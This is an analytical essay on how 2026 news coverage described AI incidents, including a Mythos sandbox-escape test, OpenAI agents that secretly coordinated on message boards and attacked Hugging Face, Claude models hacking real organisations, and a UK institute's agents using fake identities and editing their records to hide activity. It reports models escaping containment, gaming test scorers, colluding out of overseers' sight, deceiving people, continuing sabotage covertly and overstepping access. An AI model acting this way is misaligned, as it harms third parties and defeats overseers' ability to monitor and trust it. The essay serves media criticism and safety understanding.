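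Headlines in June also used "after" fairly. The headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, goes on to say that this came after the US government barred the company from giving foreigners access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) has the same structure. Most readers will take both headlines as giving a cause, and that cause is correct. The only likely confusion is over the name, since a reader who remembers the April stories could easily think the government had shut down the model from the sandbox test.

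Coverage of the unauthorised access was mixed. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote of a "leaked" model, but Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model*, applied "rogue", a loaded word in AI reporting, to the people who gained access. The word suited them better because they had deliberately broken a rule.

The sandbox test produced the worst headlines, largely because writers left out the instruction to escape. *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* (Landymore) doesn't mention until several paragraphs in that a simulated user had told the model to try. "Reckless" was Anthropic's own word, but the company had explained that it used the term loosely and did not generally mean to imply anything about the model's reasoning. Landymore also wrote that the incidents gave "a partial idea" of why Anthropic was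 hesitant about a public release, which is a weaker version of the claim in The Next Web's headline.

Other writers kept the matters apart. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* opens with the researcher getting the model's email while eating a sandwich in a park, and within a few sentences explains that researchers had asked the model to break out. *Fail Safe*, from the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, ties the decision to the model's skill at coding and security work, and its picture caption warns of havoc if the model "fell into the wrong hands". Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* also focuses on what attackers could do. The alarm in these stories is about the risk that Anthropic gave as the reason for its decision.

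### Tracing one "so"

The headline saying the model had escaped and emailed a researcher, "so the company won't release it", first appeared on The Next Web on 8 April, the day after the announcement. In 2019, the same outlet had complained about GPT-2 headlines but observed that most of the reporting beneath them was "quite deep".

Each time Anthropic explained why it had restricted the model's release, it cited the model's capabilities. In the system card, it described the model's cybersecurity skills and wrote that the decision was "largely due to these capabilities". In the chapter on the release decision, it explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, and that attackers would benefit if everyone had it. It added that its own safety policy had not required the restriction. On the launch page, Anthropic wrote that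 it had formed Project Glasswing "because of capabilities we’ve observed". The sandbox episode appears in a separate chapter on alignment, as an example of rare reckless behaviour by earlier versions.

The "so" in the headline has some justification. "Largely" leaves room for other reasons, and escaping a secured computer shows the skills that worried Anthropic. Anthropic was also worried enough about the model damaging the company's systems that it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, which it had never done before. But I think the terms of the restricted release are strong evidence against the headline.

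Anthropic gave the model to companies that run banks and maintain operating systems, and chose not to block their requests automatically, so that security teams could work freely. These choices suggest that Anthropic was not withholding the model for fear of a breakout.

The Next Web's article gives capability as Anthropic's reason near the top, but other parts are closer to the headline. It never mentions that someone told the model to escape. It presents a quotation from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a comment on the incident's implications, although Amodei is talking about "AI-powered cyber capabilities" and a more secure internet. It also contrasts Mythos with GPT-2, saying that the worry this time was not "a projection about what the model might do in adversarial hands", when Anthropic's stated reason was exactly such a projection.

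The article also claims that fixing a line of code can't solve the problem of a model that gets around isolation. Outside testers, whose results are in the system card, found that an early version was very good at escaping sandboxes through known weaknesses and configuration mistakes. But in a harder test, it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. This was a different sandbox, and a stronger model might do better, but ordinary maintenance clearly made a difference.

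The causal claim became firmer as it was repeated. Ground News, which collects and summarises coverage, lists The Next Web's story among 15 articles on its page *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Wake-up Call*. According to the page's summary, Anthropic described the model's behaviour as reckless, "prompting the restricted access policy". The summary probably drew on The Next Web, since it repeats some of that article's less obvious details, such as a cut of about $700 million to the US cybersecurity agency. Yet the line above the summary attributes the restricted launch to the model's skill at finding flaws and its low cost. The page doesn't indicate which of these two causes Anthropic gave.

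### Caution or marketing

All this assumes that Anthropic gave its real reason, which many people doubted. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Naureckas (2026), at the American media watchdog FAIR, quoted the writer Brian Phillips's view that calling something "too dangerous to release" is a familiar move in an industry given to overwrought claims. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026) and drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

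Newport gives the most specific version of the objection in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. The article argues that early independent tests made Mythos look like Anthropic's previous model tuned to do better on a few benchmarks, and that many journalists had taken the company at its word.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Willison (2026) conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought Anthropic's caution with Claude Mythos was probably warranted. He checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and found a recent fix to code that was about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who said that AI-generated security reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good. In *Claude Mythos*, the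 blogger thezvi contrasted the decision to withhold Mythos with the one on GPT-2, when OpenAI did not know what its model could do. He wrote that the fear about Mythos was concrete, because releasing it would have let anyone with a credit card find ways into nearly all major software.

Willison's evidence doesn't fully answer Newport. The maintainers were describing AI tools that people already had, so their comments fit the view that Mythos changed little. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos with its previous model is better evidence. When the company had both models attack known flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos did so 181 times. Those are Anthropic's own figures, but outside testers also found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network with no active defenders,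 which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws. Mythos seems to have been a real advance, and the restriction a reasonable response to it.

The public release that followed fits either reading. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company went from a model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were enough to a public version in less than three months. A sceptic could say that the danger passed conveniently fast. But Anthropic had said in April that it planned to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked so much that users complained.

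The two readings are also compatible, because a true warning can be good publicity. Quanta Magazine (2026) makes a related point about system cards, which companies publish voluntarily. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included a frightening anecdote about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions involved, and commentators retold it in that form. Anthropic did better, since it plainly stated that the model had been instructed to escape. However, it also included a footnote about the sandwich in the park, which didn't help readers assess the model's safety but was very useful to people writing about it.

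### The argument for loss of control

Verma and Tkeshelashvili thought that much of the discussion was about the wrong risk. Writing on 29 April, they argued that policymakers should not treat Mythos "solely" as a tool that criminals might misuse, and should also ask what a very capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some freedom and imperfectly enforced limits. (The summary above their article drops "solely" and tells policymakers to replace one view with the other, which is a harder position to defend.)

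They base their case on the behaviour that Anthropic reported, which they match to the warning signs in their institute's scheme, and on doubts about whether tests can catch it. The 24-hour review did not reveal the most worrying behaviour, which emerged later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the model had privately considered that it might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects this, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

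They also cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own. But when the testers gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models, and mostly covertly.

The coverage of hackers missed the argument's strongest point, which is that limiting access keeps a model away from people who would misuse it but doesn't stop the model from overstepping while working for a legitimate user. When Mythos shut down too many evaluation jobs, it was working for an authorised researcher who had warned it to be careful.

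Other parts of the argument are weaker. Verma and Tkeshelashvili write that the model "escaped a constrained environment" and then publicised its success, but like The Next Web, they don't mention that testers had told it to escape. They acknowledge that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. The sabotage result depends on a situation that the testers had set up, and it is better evidence of whether the model would stop sabotage than of whether it would start it. Anthropic concluded that the model had been pursuing its users' tasks by unwanted means, not a hidden goal of its own. This conclusion weakens their argument less than it might seem to, because they accept that control can fail without hidden goals.

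None of the incidents that Anthropic highlighted comes close to the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, and Verma and Tkeshelashvili treat them only as indicators of a risk. They don't say that Anthropic restricted the model because of the incidents. They do connect the unauthorised access to loss of control, but only by suggesting that outsiders could cause it, deliberately or not. So their article isn't an example of conflation, even though it discusses a lapse, a restricted release and unsanctioned actions together.

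The idea of loss of control is useful for understanding how Mythos behaved, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic withheld the model. Anthropic's disclosures in July and October that its models had acted on real outside systems gave more reason to pay attention to such behaviour. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the July incidents more of an operational failure than an alignment failure.

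## Case reports: AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

A careful reporter could separate the events of the Mythos story, because the leaks, the restricted release and the sandbox test involved different people doing different things. In the incidents that came to light from July 2026 onwards, what the AI did is harder to separate from what people did. AI agents acted on real websites and companies in ways nobody had asked for, and in nearly every case people had also left a connection open, switched off a safeguard or failed to keep watch.

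OpenAI and Anthropic each published an explanation within about a week of discovering what had happened, then a substantially different one five or six weeks later. A July news story that fairly reported the first explanation could therefore be wrong by September.

| Case | What people failed to do | What they restricted afterwards | What the models did unasked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents on a public wiki, May to July (public on 4 September) | Keep agents that should only read the web from writing to it; disclose the problem | Probably stopped the agents | Posted about 18,000 messages, sharing answers and ways around restrictions |
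| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July (OpenAI's role public on 21 July) | Act on signs seen in May; monitor the tests | Locked away the main model and delayed training | Communicated in secret, got online and broke into another company |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, from January (public on 30 July and 9 September) | Check that the tests were offline; say which targets were allowed | Paused hacking tests | Attacked real organisations |
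| UK AI Security Institute, 25 to 28 July (public on 4 August) | Watch the tests as they ran; reconsider open internet access | Stopped the tests and cut staff access to the most capable models | Used fake identities to push malicious code on a real project |
| Anthropic's web tasks, including a false police tip on 18 July (public on 9 October) | Rule out form submissions; notice the tip for two months | Switched off live internet access for internal evaluations | Invented a witness statement; worked around limits on other sites |
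| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | Unclear | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Gained limited internet access |

Most of these restrictions limit training and testing rather than release. They were responses to what models had already done, so a reporter who linked a restriction to an incident with "after" or "because" would usually be right. In contrast, Anthropic said it restricted Mythos in April because of what people might do with the model.

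### The Hugging Face intrusion

The largest case began in July, when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they were capable of, and it intended each agent to work alone and offline.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on the company's servers and obtained some private data.

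Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. It could remove confidential material from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important beyond what they marked. Their figures are probably the best available, but they mostly cover a single week and leave out the earlier warning signs and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

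Many stories reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, as OpenAI had announced in July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Describing the attack as "cheating on a test" is consistent with both accounts, unlike "stealing the answers".

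OpenAI's lapses were serious. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and breaking a ban on internet access. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board. The leaders handling the outage did not know the board's significance, so the tests resumed and the agents built another. OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in, without knowing whose it was. OpenAI realized four days later that the agent was its own.

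Better monitoring might have stopped the intrusion, but the test itself and the models' training help explain why so many agents joined in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating had both become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model. A few agents refused to join the attack, but at its height more than 90% of those active on the board took part, even though their reasoning described it as out of scope and unethical.

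OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but the model behaved far worse without them, which is hard to describe as purely a security problem.

### From "security incident" to "warning shot"

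OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the intrusion on 21 July, under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address a "security incident during model evaluation". It called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" and concluded that security and safety must keep pace with model capabilities. The announcement described the models going to "extreme lengths" and briefly mentioned a need for better alignment, but it gave more space to how models that can hack are useful to defenders, and it invited security teams to apply for access to them. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the announcement PR first and "a mea culpa second".

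Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident marked "an important moment for AI safety". By 26 August OpenAI was calling it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The company now described the agents' actions as misaligned and listed four patterns behind them: cheating to earn rewards, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. It wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", a statement that does not classify this incident as one.

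The change in wording has innocent explanations. Hugging Face had already called the break-in a security incident before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI described its July findings as preliminary. After five weeks of investigation, OpenAI had more to say about training. Still, the first wording made the event sound more familiar than it was, and some people at OpenAI had seen some of the behaviour in May.

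Fortune (2026) was already using "rogue" and "warning shot" on 22 July, before OpenAI changed its wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline that day, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), attributed the idea to the company, although OpenAI's announcement never used the word "rogue". Other early coverage was plainer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) kept to the company's account and noted that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards.

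Sources also used "warning shot" to mean different things. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026), published on 28 July, warned that hospitals, utilities and banks could face attacks by more capable AI systems. In August, OpenAI used the phrase to warn about agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed". Common Dreams quoted a researcher calling the incident "a quintessential warning shot" after a passage on how a misaligned superintelligence might wipe out humanity. The article presented this as a possibility rather than something that had begun, but it is still very different from an intrusion that people detected and stopped.

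Reporters' explanations did follow the investigations, even though their use of the phrase did not. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported on 1 September that, according to researchers, better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents, a clear change from the outlet's July story. Platformer described how the investigation had changed Cotra's own understanding of the attack. However, some of the new detail was reported in newly dramatic terms. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the agents "sacrificed their own". The investigators had found agents, sometimes under pressure from other agents, giving up a chance of passing a test by running experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

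The understatement came mostly from people who work in security. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, had called the intrusion more of a containment story than an attacker story, as McKerchar recalled a week later, and argued that long-established security basics still decided the outcome. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* treated it as a lesson for business leaders about the risks of testing. Both had a point about the lapses, but neither description leaves much room for what the models had learned in training. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. (Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.)

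General news coverage of the Hugging Face intrusion therefore reported the central fact from the start, that models had broken into another company without being instructed to. It included little about the warnings OpenAI missed, but OpenAI did not disclose the warning signs from May until August. The UN panel's view that people treated the intrusion as a cybersecurity matter by default fits the security industry much better than these news stories.

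### Anthropic's tests and a withdrawn explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, in which three models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises.

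The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that it was attacking a real company but carried on, obtaining credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. An internal research model concluded late in its run that its target was real, and stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by 30 July had not noticed anything.

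Anthropic first judged that what happened was more an operational failure than an alignment failure. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described their environment as a simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed what happened to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model had written.

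Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to identify it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

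Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its revised judgement is easier to believe because it was less flattering than the first. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing of similar severity beyond the three incidents and a fourth, from January, that the first review had missed. The failure to keep the tests offline doesn't fully explain the incidents, but Anthropic still thought that none of them would have happened without it. The company found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their exercises or tried to hide what they did.

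"Escaped" is the wrong word for these cases because the connection was already open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction making this point. Fortune used "escaped" in the web address of its story. Virtualization Review (2026) presented the disclosure as Claude going rogue, but also explained that Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet and then again concluded that it was in a simulation. The article would have prepared readers well for Anthropic's change of mind.

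Other outlets repeated Anthropic's first explanation. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reported that the company contrasted its own containment failure with the case of OpenAI's models, which had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. This was a fair report of Anthropic's account on 31 July, and the contrast about the open connection still holds.

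The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* is harder to excuse. It reports on the September findings and correctly says that no model had decided to break out. But it then repeats the explanation Anthropic had just withdrawn: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." This attributes the behaviour to a configuration error alone, when it had more than one cause. SecurityWeek covered the same findings better, reporting as a continuing concern the model's disregard for the possibility that it was harming real systems.

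The July stories about a misconfigured test were accurate about what people outside Anthropic could know, but those that called it an escape conflated an open connection with a break-out. The Next Web's September article is a clear case of understatement.

### The UK institute's open connection

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents open internet access in its tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and had developers' misuse filters switched off so that it could see the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

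In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI acknowledged that its staff had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people and had not set up monitoring that could catch such behaviour as it happened. They had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no permitted solution. However, agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, which is good evidence that the faulty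 prompt was not the only cause.

The institute stated that no model had escaped its sandbox. Scientific American titled its article *AI agents went rogue again*, and KRDO called the case the latest example of a model "going rogue". That wording could suggest an escape, but KRDO also mentioned the lowered safeguards, and Scientific American described the fake identities and the maintainer's refusal. The Decoder's article describes an agent going rogue without being told to, while its summary describes agents "simply doing what they were told". The summary also differs from AISI's account that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the assigned task, because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

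Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts responsibility on the people who ran the test. Willison doesn't understate the incident, and also quotes the institute's description of sustained, unsanctioned activity by the agents.

The coverage of this case was mostly right. The headlines focused on the deception, which was unusual and which nobody had asked for. The most useful detail missing from the shorter reports was that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

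### Agents on a German wiki

In all the cases so far, people had told the models to hack something, so a sceptic could reasonably argue that an agent told to attack will sometimes attack the wrong target. The next disclosure weakened this argument.

On 4 September Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents were looking up information on the web and were supposed to be able to read pages but not write to them. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around the restrictions on their sandboxes. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that agents that met a question early sometimes posted the answer for others to use.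 Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that when a volunteer began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

The researchers could see only what the agents had left in public. They called their analysis preliminary and could not tell whether the agents were in training or in a test. They inferred the link to OpenAI from the agents' names and from network addresses, and OpenAI soon acknowledged that the agents were its. The researchers thought this group of agents was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

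Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concluded that the case showed agents could behave like this on a completely harmless task, and that OpenAI had known about it before the Hugging Face attack. The first conclusion is well supported. The second rests largely on visits to the wiki from OpenAI's network just before the activity stopped. The visits are suggestive, but they don't establish who at the company knew or how much they understood. OpenAI's August post had mentioned "rare cases" of agents finding ways to collaborate during training, but not a wiki.

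Nolan's (2026) headline for *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* gave equal weight to the company's weeks of silence. "Secretly" is a little odd for posts on a public website, though OpenAI had not meant the agents to write there. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* linked the admission to a call for more openness about misalignment. Willison used "rogue agents" in his headline, which blames the agents, but "accidental cyberattack" in the text, which blames the company.

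These stories correctly reported both an unsanctioned action by the agents and a disclosure failure by the company, without using one to play down the other. Xinhua was the most careful, since it included the researchers' doubts and OpenAI's first reply, that it had not yet had a chance to review the findings.

### A false tip and a training pause

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Claude models using a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that normally required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the summer's hacking tests.

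One example attracted most of the attention. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working through randomly chosen webpages, inventing example tasks and performing them. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and no investigator received it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

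This is a borderline case of unsanctioned action. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anyone who sends a model to perform tasks on random live webpages should expect it to fill in some forms. On the other hand, nobody asked for a false witness statement, and most people would count a made-up lead in a murder case as destructive. The operational lapse and the model's action are about equally important.

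*Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CP24, described the event as the first known case in which "a rogue AI appears to have tried to communicate a bogus tip". The same sentence included the instructions, which many stories in April did not. But "tried" suggests that the model intended to mislead the police, when it was producing an example task. Two paragraphs later, the story moved on to corporate hacks and an "eventual existential threat to humanity". It also mentioned OpenAI's September apology for an agent that had hacked an Australian health data portal. That incident is a closer comparison, though still far more serious than filling in a form.

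Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentioned the assigned task in its summary and the victims' families in its headline. Bot Mutiny called the actions "unintended" and cited the gap in the instructions. Both got the case right. Reuters reported the facts accurately but conflated the case with much graver events by presenting them all as one sequence of rogue behaviour.

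OpenAI's September pause could lead a reporter to make the opposite mistake and be too cautious about cause. The company wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. A headline saying that a model had got online, so the company stopped training, would have been fair. The Next Web used "so" in the same way in April, but without a record to support it. A reporter is more likely to confuse this pause with the one in August, when OpenAI suspended some training on models intended for release so that it could strengthen its security after the Hugging Face attack.

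### Stories that covered several cases at once

By August there were enough incidents for journalists to write about them as a group, and conflation was easiest in this kind of coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions together and added that Anthropic had announced a model in April that the company called too powerful to release widely. The article linked that model to the intrusions by the ability to find security flaws and did not claim that the April model had misbehaved, but a hurried reader might still confuse it with the models that had attacked real companies.

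Fortune (2026) called the UK case the latest example of "going rogue", with the phrase in quotation marks, and quoted someone who objected that the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That objection is overstated, because people had told the agents to attack a fictional target, and Opus 4.7 continued after it had identified a real one.

The Record distinguished the cases in a few sentences. OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox, Anthropic's had used internet access that people had left open by mistake, and AISI's agent had relied mainly on deceiving people. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* made similar distinctions and added another incident, in which an OpenAI model also got into a real website during a test by Irregular. It said that in every case the models had done things their developers did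 not want, and argued that better-run tests would not be enough because models in everyday use have internet access anyway.

Transformer published one of the most careful accounts of the summer under a headline that used "rogue", so sorting stories by that word alone would put it among the most alarmist. The Next Web's September headline, about transcripts and models that "reached the open internet", sounds much more measured, but the article repeated an explanation Anthropic had already abandoned.

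## The argument over the word "rogue"

By the autumn, journalists and researchers were arguing about the wording of these stories as well as the incidents. On 23 September 2026 the Associated Press (AP) Stylebook, a usage guide that many newsrooms follow, posted on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". It told writers to avoid *anthropomorphic language*, wording that gives a machine human traits. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected indignant replies, some from employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

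An earlier AP announcement, Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, had already told journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or use gendered pronouns for them, and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. Most of the anger was about the unqualified statement on thinking and understanding.

AP also suggested that reporters instead explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. That would improve many stories, but the list omits what anyone had told the system to do, which was the missing fact in the worst coverage of the Mythos sandbox test. The post didn't mention the word "rogue" either. In May, AP had added an entry on "AI agent", which describes systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, according to Roush (2026) in *AP Stylebook expands artificial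 intelligence entry*. That fits an agent doing its job, but headline writers also need a short word, such as "rogue", for an agent that does something nobody asked for.

Some people wanted AP to be stricter. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported that in August someone asked AP to ban "hallucinate", the usual term for a chatbot making things up, arguing that it is inaccurate and "industry-friendly".

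Anika Collier Navaroli's Columbia Journalism Review column of 22 October, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, answered a reader's question about the AP post. On a family holiday, a young relative of Navaroli's had connected an iPad to the hotel Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier trip that the password needed only a last name and a room number. Navaroli thought it would be absurd to say that the child had gone "wild" or "escaped containment", and just as absurd to say so of an AI agent. The column advises reporters to ask experts and to read scholars who are critical of the industry. It also warns that journalists who borrow the companies' humanising language help hide the flaws that people built into the systems.

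The comparison can't show that human words are wrong for machines, because a child does have a mind, and Navaroli credits this one with "a ton of motivation". "Escaped" sounds absurd mainly because the child did nothing worse than play a game online. If the child had used another guest's name and room number to get at that guest's private files, the case would have been closer to what happened at Hugging Face, and the family would probably have wanted a stronger word.

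### The complaints about "rogue"

Critics object that the word implies an intention, and that it moves responsibility from companies to machines.

Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, makes both objections. Higgins says "rogue" implies that something independently decided to do what it was forbidden to do. The article was about OpenAI agents that had got into Australian and US government databases while collecting data, and Higgins argued that OpenAI had apparently never forbidden them to hack. The evidence for this was thin. It included a post in which Sam Altman discussed a continuing review of the agents' internet use but didn't mention whether they had been under any restrictions.

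Higgins's definition is reasonable, but it fits the Hugging Face case better than Higgins suggests. Those agents were not supposed to have internet access, and they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Higgins also calls a ban on hacking an "easy solution", but Replit's agent deleted a database after its user had told it to change nothing. Even without a ban, the lack of one doesn't amount to permission, because some limits don't need to be stated.

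The objection about responsibility has more support. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio collected headlines on the Hugging Face intrusion, including the Washington Post's "OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked another company" and Wired's "OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face". In *The System From Nowhere* (2026), Salvaggio complains that such wording leaves out the people who set up the test and removed the model's safeguards. Salvaggio's *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026) makes the same point: "Less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" That essay also objects to the phrase "1,200 agents" because it suggests 1,200 independent systems, when nearly all were copies of a single model.

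Others made the same complaint about blame. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the message seemed to be "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". In *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) called the language convenient for technology companies and quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that such language makes controlling AI even harder.

But OpenAI's announcement of the intrusion didn't contain the word "rogue". The New York Times' headline, which Salvaggio also quotes, was "OpenAI says its models went rogue and attacked a digital library". Like The Philadelphia Inquirer, the newspaper attributed the word to OpenAI. CEPA's *When you talk to your pet brick, does it talk back* insists that AI does not "escape" or "go rogue" and that the trouble is an engineering problem. It was closer to the truth in suspecting the headline writers.

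Safety researchers had used "rogue" for years to describe something much worse. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* is about systems that act without human checks in ways that could be catastrophically harmful. So when a reporter calls an agent "rogue" for filling in a police form, readers who know the older use will associate the incident with catastrophe. This is a better reason to avoid the word than the argument about blame, because it applies whatever readers conclude about the company.

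Naming the machine as the actor doesn't logically excuse anyone. "Dog attacks postman" is a normal headline, and few people would take it to mean that the owner had done nothing wrong. People may still blame a company less when they read that its model "went rogue", but only experiments can settle whether they do. The same is true of Davis's view, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, that describing AI in human terms exaggerates the threat.

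### What the substitutes lose

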